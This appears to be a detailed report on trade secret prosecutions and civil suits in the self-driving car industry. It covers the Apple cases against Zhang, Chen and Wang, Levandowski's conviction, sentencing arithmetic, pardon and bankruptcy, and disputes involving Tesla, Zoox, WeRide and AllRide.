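On 7 July 2018 the FBI learned that Zhang had bought a last-minute ticket to China for that day. Agents arrested him at San Jose airport after he had gone through security. The affidavit records a round-trip ticket, which is weaker evidence that he meant to stay away than the one-way ticket Bloomberg later described. A grand jury indicted him on 12 July, and he pleaded not guilty, according to *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2018). Courthouse News reported that by then he was free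 on a $300,000 bond with a GPS tracker.

The tracker led to a hearing in December 2019, which also covered Chen. Prosecutors wanted both men monitored until trial. The men's lawyer, Daniel Olmos, said they had family reasons to visit China and had kept to the conditions of their release. "This is not an espionage case," he told Judge Edward Davila, according to Reuters' *Apple has 'deep concerns' that ex-employees accused of theft will flee* (2019). Apple sent three employees to court in support of the prosecutors, including a CIA veteran who advised its security group. A prosecutor read a statement from Apple saying it feared the men would not see the case through.

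The prosecutor also told the court that Zhang's wife said he had tried to flee to Canada when agents searched their home. Agents found a laptop at the bottom of a laundry hamper during the search, and prosecutors alleged that the laptop held trade secrets about Ethernet technology from Marvell, the chip supplier where Zhang had worked before Apple. Davila kept Zhang's tracker on, citing two attempts to leave the country since the investigation began, and called his behaviour "impulsive". Warwick's *Engineer who stole Apple car secrets must remain electronically monitored* reports that Davila let Chen's tracker come off because he was not convinced that Chen would run.

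More than two years later, on 22 August 2022, Zhang changed his plea to guilty on the indictment's single count, and Davila sealed the plea agreement, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2022). Zhang never pleaded guilty to anything concerning Marvell.

Before sentencing, prosecutors asked for a year in prison. They argued this would deter other Silicon Valley employees, according to Law360's *USA v. Zhang*. On 5 February 2024 Davila sentenced Zhang to 120 days, three years of supervised release and $146,984 in restitution, an amount the two sides had agreed on. The *Criminal Minutes* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California record no fine. Davila called the offence non-violent, recommended a minimum-security camp near Zhang's family in San Jose, and gave him until 19 June to report to prison.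 Zhang also forfeited his interest in a dozen seized items or sets of items, including confidential documents from Apple, several sets from Marvell, and papers from the chip manufacturer TSMC.

Davila lowered Zhang's sentence in two steps. The first was a departure under § 5K1.1 of the federal sentencing guidelines, which give each offence a level and recommend longer terms for higher levels. Under § 5K1.1, a judge may go below the recommended range if the government files a motion stating that the defendant gave substantial assistance in investigating or prosecuting another person. Prosecutors filed that motion for Zhang, and Davila took two levels off. He then granted a variance, a sentence outside the guideline range based on wider considerations such as the defendant's history and the nature of the offence.

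The motion means the government credited Zhang with real help against somebody else. The plea agreement is sealed, so the public does not know whom he helped investigate or what he said. His 120-day sentence is therefore a poor guide to what a court would impose for the same theft on someone who had not cooperated. The restitution figure is an equally poor guide to the value of the schematics, because the parties negotiated it and the minutes give no breakdown.

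### Jizhong Chen

Chen, a hardware engineer, had been at Apple for only about six months when a colleague reported him. According to Caixin Global (2019), the colleague saw him taking photographs with a wide-angle lens inside the project's secure workspace on 11 January 2019. Photographing a screen doesn't create a download record, so Apple might never have detected it from its logs.

Chen let Apple's security staff look through his computer and phone. According to the FBI, they found that he had backed up his entire work computer to a personal hard drive, against company policy. The drive held more than 2,000 files with confidential material, including manuals and schematics. Investigators also found about 100 photographs taken inside the building, many showing his computer screen. As a precaution, Apple's system displayed the user's name on screen, and the name appeared in the pictures.

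CNN (2019) reported that the criminal charge was based on two of the photographs. One showed an assembly drawing of a wire harness, the bundle of cables that connects a car's electrical parts. The other showed a diagram of how the sensors worked with the rest of the car to let it drive itself. Apple told the FBI that disclosure of the material on Chen's devices would be "enormously damaging".

Chen called the backup an "insurance policy". Apple had put him on a performance improvement plan in December 2018, and he feared losing his job. NBC Bay Area's *Another Apple Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Vehicle Trade Secrets* reported Apple's reply that the confidential material predated the plan. Some of the photographs dated back to June. Apple also learned that he had applied for two outside jobs, one at a Chinese self-driving company that competed directly with its project. He had not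 mentioned that application. Prosecutors have not publicly named the company or alleged that it received anything.

A jury could take "insurance policy" to mean that Apple's files would make Chen more attractive to his next employer. In that case he was close to admitting the intent that the crime requires, because intending to benefit himself economically is enough. Jurors could also decide that he meant to keep a record of his work in case of a dispute over his dismissal, which would break Apple's rules without necessarily being this crime. His job application supports the prosecutors' reading, but many people who expect to be fired look for work elsewhere.

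The FBI arrested Chen in January 2019, before a trip to China that he said was to visit his sick father. Reuters said he was arrested at a train station on his way to San Francisco airport, whereas NBC Bay Area, citing the complaint, said the arrest came a day before the flight. He surrendered his passport and posted $100,000 in bail. Two months before the arrest, the Justice Department had announced its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and trade secret theft linked to China. According to Reuters, Chen was a US citizen who had emigrated in 1991, though early reports called him a Chinese citizen. The FBI agent who wrote the complaint saw no connection with Zhang's case.

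Prosecutors later used documents from Chen's former employers, including General Electric and the defence contractor Raytheon, to argue that he might flee. Agents had found the documents at his second home in Maryland, where his wife and son lived. One of them, dated 2011, concerned the Patriot missile, and the government had classified it as "confidential", its lowest level of secrecy. Olmos described it as a single piece of paper "sitting in a box somewhere". Prosecutors did not add a charge over the documents at the time, and the documents have no bearing on whether Chen stole from Apple, except perhaps to suggest that he habitually kept papers from his jobs.

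Chen pleaded not guilty to the single count against him. The case was still pending five years after his arrest, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2024). Any later outcome would appear on the San Jose federal court's docket, number 19-cr-00056.

### Weibao Wang

Wang left Apple two weeks before Zhang resigned, although prosecutors charged him last. He had joined in March 2016 as a software engineer on the Annotation Team, which developed algorithms to speed up marking real-world objects in data. His job gave him broad access to the project's databases.

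According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023), Wang accepted a job in November 2017 as a staff engineer at the American subsidiary of a Chinese company that was developing self-driving cars. He did not tell Apple about the job for more than four months. He emailed his resignation to his supervisor on 3 April 2018 and did not say at his exit interview where he was going. His last day was 16 April.

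In May, the same month it examined Zhang's activity, Apple reviewed the access logs for the project's databases and found that Wang had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his final days at the company. Apple may have widened its search after catching Zhang, though prosecutors have not described such a link.

FBI agents searched Wang's home in Mountain View on 27 June, the same day they searched Zhang's. Wang was there and told them he had no plans to travel. The agents took his devices but did not arrest him. At 8:34 that evening he bought a one-way ticket to Guangzhou, and his flight left San Francisco at about 11:55 p.m. Investigators later found that his desktop computer and an external drive held large quantities of Apple's data, including what prosecutors call the project's entire source code.

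The grand jury charged six counts of theft and attempted theft, one for each category of material:

| Count | Date alleged | Material | What the term usually means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 2016 | Entire autonomy source code | The full set of programs for driving the vehicle |
| 2 | 18 April 2018 | Tracking | Following other road users from one moment to the next |
| 3 | 15 April 2018 | Behaviour planner | Choosing a manoeuvre, such as giving way or changing lanes |
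| 4 | 14 April 2018 | Architecture design | How the parts of the system fit together |
| 5 | April 2018 | Descriptions of hardware systems | The system's modules, power supply and inputs |
| 6 | 15 April 2018 | Motion planner | Working out the exact path and speed |

The dates help prosecutors on some counts more than on others. Four of the dates fall within a few days of Wang's departure, and the date for the tracking material is two days after his last day at Apple. The source code is dated August 2016, only five months after he joined and 15 months before he accepted the other job, so a defence lawyer could argue that he copied it for his work. Yet the indictment also describes the code on his devices as the version that existed around the time he left. Perhaps he copied it in 2016 and kept updating the copy, but prosecutors have not explained the date.

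Prosecutors have one kind of evidence against Wang that they did not report against Zhang or Chen. Most of the files were last opened after he had left Apple, while he was working for the Chinese company's subsidiary. This undercuts any suggestion that he had forgotten to delete them, but it does not show that he used them in his new job.

The grand jury returned the indictment on 11 April 2023, and a court unsealed it in May. The timing may be due to the general five-year federal limit for bringing charges, which would have expired three days later for the earliest of the April 2018 dates. The limit does not protect a person who flees from justice, and prosecutors may be relying on that exception for the 2016 count.

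Wang faces prison only if he returns or the United States can bring him back. At the 2019 hearing over Zhang and Chen, a prosecutor said that extraditing either man from China would be difficult or impossible. Wang had been gone for more than a year. Officials said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Five Cases as Part of Recently Launched Disruptive Technology* that they believed he was working for an unnamed self-driving competitor in China. NTD cited media reports that Wang had worked for an electric vehicle start-up owned by the Chinese technology company Baidu.

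The same announcement accused Wang of stealing source code "in order to market it to Chinese competitors". This goes further than the indictment, where prosecutors allege that he meant to benefit someone other than Apple but describe no offer or sale.

*USA v. Wang*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, argued that Wang's escape only hours before his likely capture showed the value of Apple's protective measures, particularly its "periodic" log reviews. The indictment only partly supports this, since it mentions one review, in the month after Wang left, and does not describe it as routine. The review gave investigators a reason to look at him and probably led to the recovery of the files. But it came too late to stop him from taking them, and he had more than two months in which he could have copied them again.

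### How close the Wang case comes to the theft of an AI system

Zhang's schematics described a board for processing sensor data, and the photographs in Chen's case showed wiring and the arrangement of sensors. A competitor with both would have learned something about Apple's equipment but almost nothing about how Apple's software determined when to brake. Wang allegedly took the software that handled such decisions. The tracking code would predict where a cyclist was heading, the behaviour planner would determine whether to give way, and the motion planner would turn that decision into a path. These are the central functions of a self-driving system, and a rival could study or adapt the software without building any of Apple's hardware.

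Wang's job was also closely related to machine learning. Marking objects by hand is slow and expensive, so algorithms that speed it up would be useful to any company training a driving model. The indictment does not list these algorithms separately, so it is unclear whether the source code he allegedly took included them.

It is also unclear how much of a trained AI system the files contained. None of the six counts mentions model weights or recorded driving data. Companies often store large trained models apart from their source code, so a copy of the "entire" source code may include the instructions for training a model but not the trained model itself. Planning software can also consist largely of rules that engineers write by hand, with little or no machine learning. If Apple's code was like this, Wang is accused of taking a driving program that included AI and the designs for running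 it, but not necessarily a trained model.

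## The prosecution and pardon of Anthony Levandowski

Levandowski was sentenced to 18 months in prison, compared with 120 days for Zhang, but he served none of it because President Donald Trump pardoned him before he had to report. The case never reached a jury because he pleaded guilty to stealing one planning spreadsheet, and prosecutors dropped the counts over Google's lidar designs.

### The 33 files

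On 15 August 2019, a little over two years after Judge Alsup's referral, a federal grand jury in San Jose indicted Levandowski on 33 counts, each covering one file. The case came before Alsup. David Anderson, the chief federal prosecutor for the district, said that everyone has the right to change jobs but not to "fill our pockets on the way out the door", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2019).

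The list of files in the U.S. Department of Justice indictment breaks down like this:

| Type of file | Counts | Where Google kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver circuits and modules, which detect the returning light | 12 | SVN repository |
| Layouts of the boards that transmit the laser light | 6 | SVN repository |
| Circuits that control the laser pulses, including one set of simulations | 5 | SVN repository |
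| Motor designs | 2 | SVN repository |
| A flexible circuit board | 1 | SVN repository |
| Instructions for calibrating, tuning or testing lidar | 4 | Google Drive |
| Engineering presentations | 2 | Google Drive |
| Weekly progress and planning document | 1 | Google Drive |

Of the 33 counts, 28 concern circuit designs and instructions, and many are repetitive. The receiver schematic, a digital-to-analogue converter and a flip-flop (a circuit that stores a single bit) each appear three times, once for each of three lidar designs. Converters and flip-flops are textbook electronics, so the secret would have had to lie in how Google used them. If a jury had found that use ordinary in one design, prosecutors could easily have lost the matching counts for the other two.

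Prosecutors also alleged that Levandowski had been involved with a competing lidar company while he was working on Google's lidar. In 2012, without telling Google, he helped form Odin Wave, a small firm in Berkeley that later became Tyto LiDAR. By 2015 Tyto was trying to sell its technology to self-driving companies, including Uber, and Ottomotto bought it in May 2016. None of the counts concerned Tyto, so at a trial prosecutors would probably have used the allegation only as background on his motives.

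### Why the plea rested on a spreadsheet

Levandowski's lawyers did not deny that he still had Google documents after he left. In its *United States' Sentencing Memorandum* (2020), the U.S. Attorney's Office wrote that the dispute was always going to be over whether it could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that each of the 33 files was a trade secret.

In November and December 2019 the two sides argued over a bill of particulars, a document in which prosecutors spell out their allegations in more detail. The prosecutors maintained that each file was a trade secret as a whole. This spared them from identifying a particular component or measurement, as Waymo had done in the civil suit with mixed results. But it let the defence argue that a schematic built from well-known circuits was hardly secret. Jurors would have had to choose between rival experts on each file. If they decided that a file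 was not a secret, prosecutors could fall back on the attempt charges.

All this became unnecessary in March 2020, when Levandowski agreed to plead guilty to count 33, which concerned a file called "Chauffeur TL weekly updates – Q4 2015", and prosecutors agreed to drop the other 32 counts. The file, a 61-page spreadsheet, set quarterly goals for Project Chauffeur and listed the many technical problems its engineers had overcome. Alsup had looked through it during a closed part of a hearing in December 2019.

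This spreadsheet fits the legal definition of a trade secret better than most of the circuits do. A competitor could not work out Google's internal goals by taking its sensors apart, and no textbook would list the problems its team had run into. The spreadsheet's value is also easy to explain to people who know nothing about lasers. The timing looked bad for Levandowski too, because he downloaded it on 11 January 2016, while he and Uber were negotiating payments tied to lidar milestones, and last opened it on 24 February, two days after Uber and Ottomotto signed a draft term sheet.

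According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Signs Agreement To Plead Guilty*, Levandowski admitted that the file was a trade secret, that he had downloaded it intending to benefit himself and Uber, and that he had opened it after resigning. He also accepted up to $1.5 million as a reasonable estimate of the loss. He acknowledged downloading the 14,000 SVN files and moving them to his own laptop, but he did not have to concede that any of them was a trade secret, so his lawyers could keep arguing that he had never used Google's designs. He had also filed for bankruptcy about two weeks earlier, which must have made a long trial with paid experts less attractive.

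### The whole-repository defence

The figure most often quoted against Levandowski is 14,000 files, but his lawyers had a good answer to it. The SVN repository ran on Subversion, which engineers use to track versions of their files. The Waymo engineer who set up the server testified that looking at even one file required a "checkout" command, which automatically downloaded everything. Packet Storm's *Levandowski Asks Judge Not To Send Him To Prison Over IP Theft* reports that the same engineer said "we all do full checkouts" and felt uncomfortable that lawyers were treating this as suspicious.

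The prosecutors replied that Levandowski, unlike the engineers who did this routinely, was a senior manager who used the repository only once, while he was in serious talks with Uber and recruiting Google colleagues for his new company. Three days later he copied all the files to his personal MacBook. On 20 December 2015 he met Kalanick to discuss the purchase of his company, and the next day he uploaded Google lidar files to his personal Dropbox account. He never returned any of the files.

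The engineer's testimony undermines the inference that Levandowski must have been hoarding because he took so much. It also makes the prosecutors' complaint that he was "indiscriminately taking the entire SVN repository" look unfair, since he could not have downloaded less. However, the checkout explains only the first copy, on a Google-owned laptop. Subversion did not require him to make the second copy on his own computer or to put lidar files on Dropbox, so the case against him would be nearly as strong if the repository had held 200 files.

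His lawyers' other main argument was that neither Google's experts nor federal investigators had found any use of the files. Prosecutors could show that Levandowski had opened the spreadsheet after leaving Google, but not what he did with it. They wrote that it was "not difficult to imagine" him consulting its goals while he bargained with Uber, and "plausible" that he turned to it when his new team ran into problems. This was reasonable speculation, but their case didn't depend on it, because he had already admitted the intent that the crime requires.

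Levandowski then tried to limit what Alsup would read about him before sentencing. He wanted the probation officer, who prepares a report for the judge on the defendant and the offence, to remove the passages on his talks with Uber and on the wider charges, because there had been no trial and nobody had cross-examined the evidence. The prosecutors had the stronger argument, because a federal statute places no limit on the information about a defendant's conduct that a judge may consider at sentencing, and the facts generally need only be more likely true than not. A judge can therefore weigh the rest of what a defendant did even when the plea covers a single count.

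### Whether punishment would discourage people from changing jobs

Some of Levandowski's supporters wrote to Alsup that Levandowski's actions were not so bad. They suggested that a long prison term might discourage Silicon Valley engineers from moving between companies, which the region's technology industry depends on.

The prosecutors said Levandowski could instead have resigned and advised Uber using his experience, collected his Google bonus and left to run a university lab, or founded a company. Several people from Project Chauffeur had founded companies, some in the same industry, without trouble from Google or the police. They included Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, and Jiajun Zhu, who ran the robotics company Nuro.

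These examples are fairly convincing. Google had let senior people leave and compete with it, but Levandowski had also copied files. His conviction makes it no riskier to take skills or memories to a new employer. Files are still a worry, because engineers often have old work documents on their own devices and cannot easily tell which of them a court would call trade secrets. Even the lawyers in this case expected to need experts for that. But an engineer who merely forgets to delete something lacks the intent that the crime requires, so the lesson for most people is to clear their devices before they start negotiating with a competitor.

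Some supporters also argued that the files were Levandowski's life's work. That argument doesn't help legally, because Google owned the files. Prosecutors said it was also untrue, because dozens of colleagues had produced the designs and solved the problems recorded in the spreadsheet. They said the theft had hurt some of those colleagues too. People who followed him to Ottomotto believed they were building a company from scratch, and some did not know that he had planned all along to sell it to Uber.

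### The sentencing sum

The federal sentencing guidelines are advisory, but judges start from them. For trade secret theft, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2015) sets a base of 6 levels and adds more according to the loss. Both sides and the probation officer agreed on the sum for Levandowski:

1. Base level: 6.
2. Loss of more than $550,000 but no more than $1.5 million: add 14, which makes 20.
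3. Accepting responsibility by pleading guilty: subtract 3, which makes 17.

For someone with no criminal record, level 17 carries a sentencing range of 24 to 30 months. The loss accounted for 14 of the 20 levels before the discount, so a different valuation would have changed the result far more than anything else in dispute. If the court had put the loss just above $25 million, the loss table would have added 22 levels instead of 14, for a total of 28. After the same discount, the level would have been 25 and the range 57 to 71 months, more than twice as long.

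| Estimated loss | Levels added | Level after the plea discount | Recommended prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,500 or less | 0 | 4 | 0 to 6 months |
| More than $550,000, up to $1.5 million (the agreed figure) | 14 | 17 | 24 to 30 months |
| More than $1.5 million, up to $3.5 million | 16 | 19 | 30 to 37 months |
| More than $25 million, up to $65 million | 22 | 25 | 57 to 71 months |

The discount in the first row is only two levels because a third level is available only for more serious offences. The ranges come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2014) and had not changed by 2020. The loss brackets stayed the same from 2015 until the Commission raised them for inflation in its *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026), and a loss must now fall between $750,000 and $2 million to add the same 14 levels, as Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*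 reported.

Whether a court arrives at a loss of $1 million or $30 million depends on how it measures the loss. Under the sentencing guidelines, the loss is a reasonable estimate of the harm that the theft caused or the harm that the thief intended, whichever is greater. For a trade secret, the judge can consider what it cost to develop or how much value it lost. These two measures give very different results in Levandowski's case. Everything in the repository might have cost an enormous amount to develop, but Google still had all its designs, and they may have lost hardly any value if Uber never used them.

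Courts have faced the same problem in other industries. Yu Xue, a scientist at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, and her business partner Tao Li pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal its trade secrets for their own company. Everyone agreed that GlaxoSmithKline had lost no money, but prosecutors still asked for a longer sentence based on loss, according to the appeal opinion published by FindLaw.

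Levandowski's plea agreement did not establish what the files were worth. It capped the loss at $1.5 million, exactly the top of a sentencing guidelines bracket, above which the offense level would have risen by two. That figure looks like the result of bargaining. The $756,499.22 in restitution he agreed to pay Waymo falls within the same bracket, but it doesn't measure the files' value either, because it covered what Waymo and Google had spent helping the government's investigation. The guidelines exclude such costs from the loss.

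The guidelines would also have added two levels if Levandowski had known or intended that the secrets would leave the United States, or four if he had known or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Neither increase applied, because he was moving between jobs in Mountain View and San Francisco.

### Eighteen months

The prosecutors asked for 27 months, the middle of the range. They argued that without prison, the penalty for stealing trade secrets risked becoming "merely a cost of doing business". Levandowski asked for 12 months of home confinement. He had recently had pneumonia twice and argued, according to The Edge Singapore, that prison at the height of the coronavirus pandemic could be a "death sentence". He wrote to Alsup that he had lost his reputation, his money and many of his friends. His new company, Pronto, was developing self-driving trucks without lidar.

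On 4 August 2020 Alsup sentenced Levandowski to 18 months, six months below the bottom of the sentencing range. Alsup called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen and "massive in scale". That description hardly fits the theft of one spreadsheet, so he must have been considering the wider downloads, as the prosecutors had urged.

Alsup gave some ground to the defence on how useful the files were. In 2017 he had found provisionally that information from them had "seeped into" Uber's lidar work. Now, according to Courthouse News, he said that Uber's design was probably going to differ from Waymo's anyway and that much of the material had turned out to be "not too relevant". But he said a competitor would still have wanted it, as any football coach would want the other team's game plan. That comparison fits the planning spreadsheet much better than the circuit diagrams.

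Alsup chose prison mainly to deter others. He thought most engineers who found themselves in Levandowski's position a few years later would take the risk if the worst outcome was home confinement and they had a fair chance of never getting caught. SiliconANGLE (2020) quoted him as saying that when billions are at stake, "good people will do terrible things". In Fortune's *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google* (2020), James Pooley, a leading trade secrets lawyer, called the case the most closely watched of its kind "in a long, long time".

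The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* lists the other penalties as the agreed restitution, three years of supervised release and a $95,000 fine. The fine was more than twice the $40,000 the probation officer had recommended, but it was the amount Levandowski's lawyers had proposed. They had also proposed that he give 12 speeches to aspiring engineers about his crime. Alsup adopted the idea and chose the title, "Why I Went to Federal Prison".

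Judge Alsup did not want Levandowski to go to prison until prisons were safe from Covid-19. He said he was willing to wait even a year, and set the next court date for 9 February 2021.

### The pardon

Trump gave Levandowski a full pardon about three weeks before that date, in January 2021. The White House announced it at the very end of Trump's first term, along with pardons for 72 other people and shorter sentences for 70 more. Alsup had delayed the start of Levandowski's sentence because of Covid-19, so he had not served any of it. Without the delay, he would probably have served several months by then.

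The White House explained the pardon by saying that Levandowski had led Google's work on self-driving technology, had pleaded guilty to only "a single criminal count arising from civil litigation", had suffered significant consequences, and planned to use his talents for the public good. It also quoted Alsup, who had called him a "brilliant, groundbreaking engineer that our country needs". Supporters of the pardon included the investors Peter Thiel and Blake Masters; Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual reality company Oculus; and Miles Ehrlich, one of Levandowski's defence lawyers.

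In explaining the pardon, the White House cited Judge Alsup's praise of Levandowski as a brilliant engineer and said he had pleaded guilty to a single count arising from civil litigation. Quoting the praise was misleading, because Alsup gave it at the hearing where he sentenced Levandowski to prison. The remark about a single count is accurate but omits the 32 others that prosecutors dropped as part of the plea deal. Alsup's criminal referral did come out of a civil case, but the count was an ordinary felony that Levandowski had admitted. The White House did not argue that Levandowski was innocent or that Alsup had made a legal mistake.

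Alsup had wanted engineers to see that someone like Levandowski would go to prison, but the presidential pardon showed them that a defendant with influential friends might avoid it. Such pardons are too rare for a thief to count on, though, and this one did not affect Levandowski's largest penalty, his debt to Google.

### The $179 million award and the bankruptcy

Google started private arbitration against Levandowski on 28 October 2016, four months before Waymo sued Uber. The arbitrators decided that he and his co-founder Lior Ron had competed unfairly and broken their contracts and duty of loyalty to Google by using its technology and employees to start a rival, as Dave reported for Reuters. The arbitrators issued their final award in December 2019, and Ron settled for $9.7 million the following February. On 4 March 2020 a San Francisco court confirmed the award against Levandowski, who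 owed Google $179,047,998.64.

The $179 million arbitration award is about 210 times his criminal fine and restitution combined. The arbitration covered the way he left and the colleagues he took with him as well as the technology, so the two amounts are for different wrongs, and the $179 million is not the value of the stolen files.

Levandowski filed for bankruptcy the same day. Business Insider reported that he estimated his assets at $50 million to $100 million and his debts at $100 million to $500 million. Google's claim made up more than 98% of what his creditors sought.

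Levandowski thought that Uber should pay. When Uber agreed to buy his companies in April 2016, an affiliate called Apparate promised to indemnify him by covering the cost of certain claims against him, and Uber gave a limited guarantee of that promise. Uber now refused to pay, and in July 2020 he sued it in the bankruptcy court. Uber responded with its own claims, including fraud. Such a promise can weaken deterrence, because an engineer has less reason to fear claims that his next employer has agreed to cover. But Levandowski's experience shows that the employer may contest the promise when payment is due.

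The pardon did not settle Levandowski's dispute with Uber and Google in bankruptcy court. Early in 2021, Uber accused him of using "legally dubious techniques" to keep his wealth from his creditors. The bankruptcy judge, Hannah Blumenstiel, said she viewed many of his transactions just before the filing with "an incredibly jaundiced eye", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Uber and Google also objected to $7 million he had put into a charitable trust in December 2016, less than two months after Google began the arbitration.

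A ten-day trial over the indemnity was due to start on 14 February 2022. Four days before it, Levandowski, Uber and Google signed a settlement. His lawyers set out the terms in Keller Benvenutti Kim's *Motion Pursuant to 11 U.S.C. §§ 105(a) and 363(b)* (2022):

- Uber would pay Google an undisclosed amount directly, and pay another $2 million to Levandowski for his creditors.
- Levandowski would give up the indemnity, his suit against Uber and his appeal against the $179 million judgment.
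- The charitable trust would return the $7 million.

His bankruptcy estate would also pay Google up to $30 million through a trust, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Uber Engineer Approved to Shop Bankruptcy Plan for Votes* (2022). Blumenstiel approved the plan on 21 April 2022, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Uber Engineer Wins Approval of Bankruptcy Plan, Google Deal* (2022) reported. The public copy of the *Settlement Agreement* (2022) redacts Uber's payment to Google, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $179 million Google recovered. Uber had already given Waymo shares worth about $245 million over its hiring of Levandowski.

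## Civil suits over driving code and the China Initiative

Waymo's suit against Uber led to criminal charges, but three other suits involving self-driving companies, filed in 2018 and 2019, led to none that are publicly known. Yet two of the three concerned driving software, which is closer to AI than Google's lidar designs are. In the same years the Justice Department brought dozens of cases under its China Initiative, but few were related to AI.

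### Tesla's Autopilot code

Guangzhi Cao worked for two years on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In January 2019 he joined the American unit of Xpeng, the company Zhang had planned to join when he left Apple. Tesla sued Cao that year for misappropriating trade secrets and breaching his contract and duty of loyalty. According to the South China Morning Post's *Tesla drops lawsuit against former engineer, ending theft allegations*, Tesla claimed that he had uploaded copies of Autopilot source code to a personal cloud account while he still worked there. Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit against engineer who it claims stole Autopilot source code* describes a more serious accusation, that Cao moved the code to his own device by AirDrop and sold it to Xpeng.

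Cao admitted copying the code to his cloud account but denied stealing it. Tesla never made Xpeng a defendant, and Xpeng said it had developed its self-driving system independently. Tesla and Cao settled in April 2021, so no court ruled on the claim of a sale. Qian (2021) reported in *Tesla, Ex-Staffer Reach Settlement Over Alleged Autopilot Source Code Theft* that Cao apologised for still having the code after he left Tesla. He also paid Tesla a confidential sum, which Ren described as a token amount. By then he had also left Xpeng.

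Such a small payment could mean that Tesla had found no sign of its code at Xpeng, or that Cao had little money to pay. Cao faced far milder consequences than Zhang, who received a prison sentence, even though the two were accused of similar conduct and Cao's files were closer to AI.

The difference may have come partly from the employers. Apple gave its evidence to the FBI, whereas Tesla sued Cao, who was working for an American subsidiary and was subject to a civil court's jurisdiction. The suit may have worked well enough that prosecution seemed unnecessary. Prosecutors have not explained why they did not charge Cao or said whether they considered it.

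### Tesla v. Zoox

Tesla's other suit of 2019 accused Zoox and several former Tesla employees of stealing information that would help Zoox "leapfrog past years of work" on warehousing, logistics and inventory control (*Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief*, 2019). The four people Tesla sued had all gone to work for Zoox, according to Corbett (2019) in *Tesla Accuses Former Employees and Start-Up Zoox of Stealing Trade Secrets*. The files had nothing to do with driving, but the suit is sometimes listed with the AI cases because Zoox was developing a self-driving car.

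Zoox settled with Tesla in April 2020 and admitted more than Uber had. In a statement quoted in Motor Authority's *Self-driving car startup settles with Tesla over allegedly stolen data*, it acknowledged that some new hires had Tesla documents on shipping, receiving and warehouse procedures when they joined its logistics team. The admission covered only possession of the documents, which was less than Tesla had alleged. Zoox paid Tesla an undisclosed amount and agreed to an audit to check that no employee had kept or was using Tesla's confidential information. Simpson (2020), in *Tesla Settles Trade Secret Fight With Self-Driving Startup*, reported that the settlement also included three of the former employees.

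### WeRide v. Huang and AllRide

WeRide, another self-driving company, removed its chief executive, Jing Wang, in January 2018. It alleged that he then founded a competitor, AllRide, and hid his part in it. WeRide claimed that by July its head of hardware, Kun Huang, was secretly working for AllRide while still on WeRide's payroll. He had also downloaded an unusually large amount of data from WeRide's servers and copied folders to a USB device. Davila, the judge in the Zhang and Chen cases, described the dispute in *WeRide Corp. et al v. Huang et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020).

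WeRide based its claim that AllRide was using WeRide's source code on a video. In October 2018, WeRide sent an investigator to an AllRide recruiting event, where Huang showed the video of a car without a safety driver stopping for pedestrians and changing lanes to pass a slower vehicle. AllRide was only a few months old, and WeRide's expert, Matthew Walter, concluded that it could not have developed these abilities by itself in that time. AllRide replied that its engineers had started before Huang arrived and had built on Autoware, an open-source driving program.

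In July 2019 AllRide let WeRide inspect what it said was its code from the previous October, so that the two companies' code could be compared. An AllRide engineer, Yahui Liu, had testified that the car in the video measured the speed of the vehicle ahead and changed lanes if that vehicle was too slow. Walter found that the code could not make such decisions. AllRide then said that the car had followed waypoints, which are coordinates set in advance, and that the company had not kept the waypoint files. This explanation conflicted with Liu's testimony that the car responded to the vehicle ahead. One of AllRide's experts thought the lane change was possible with the code, the waypoints and a remote control.

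WeRide called the code a fake. Davila did not conclude that it was, but he found real doubts about its authenticity. He also found that nobody could resolve those doubts, because AllRide had destroyed the emails that might have settled the question.

When AllRide set up its email server in July 2018, a co-founder set it to delete every message after 90 days instead of keeping the default, which was to store messages for two years and then archive them. AllRide said the change saved a few hundred dollars a month. It left the setting on after WeRide sued in November, and after Davila issued an injunction in March 2019 that forbade it to destroy relevant documents. AllRide turned the setting off in June but didn't tell the court until two months later, the night before a hearing on documents. Many of those documents no longer existed.

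AllRide could collect no more than 48 emails from Huang's account for any month before March 2019, but at least 845 for each month from March onwards. The lost emails included weekly reports in which engineers, at Huang's request, had named the code files they were working on. Those reports could have shown whether the code AllRide handed over was the code in the video.

Other evidence disappeared at telling moments:

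| Date | What had just happened | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | WeRide and Huang had agreed that he would leave, because he had been recruiting its staff | Huang wiped one WeRide laptop and deleted files from another before returning them |
| 1 October 2018 | WeRide sent Wang a letter that raised the possibility of a lawsuit | Huang traded in his own working laptop at an Apple store for a gift card |
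| December 2018 to February 2019 | WeRide had sued | AllRide deleted two of Wang's email accounts, one of them under the name "Jack" |
| Late March 2019 | Davila had issued the injunction | Huang altered more than 1,000 source code files on a laptop he had to surrender, and AllRide deleted the email account of Wang's wife |

Huang said he had wiped the first laptop to remove personal photographs and tax returns, which is plausible on its own. But in the two days after he agreed to leave, he had searched online for the consequences of soliciting employees, and he later testified that he was worried WeRide might sue him.

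Davila described the destruction AllRide admitted as "staggering". To end the case over lost electronic evidence, he had to find that the defendants intended to deprive WeRide of it, and he inferred that intent from the pattern of destruction. He also held Wang responsible, although Wang did not officially become AllRide's chief executive until July 2019. Wang's wife owned the parent company, Wang received the weekly engineering reports, and AllRide's managers reported to him.

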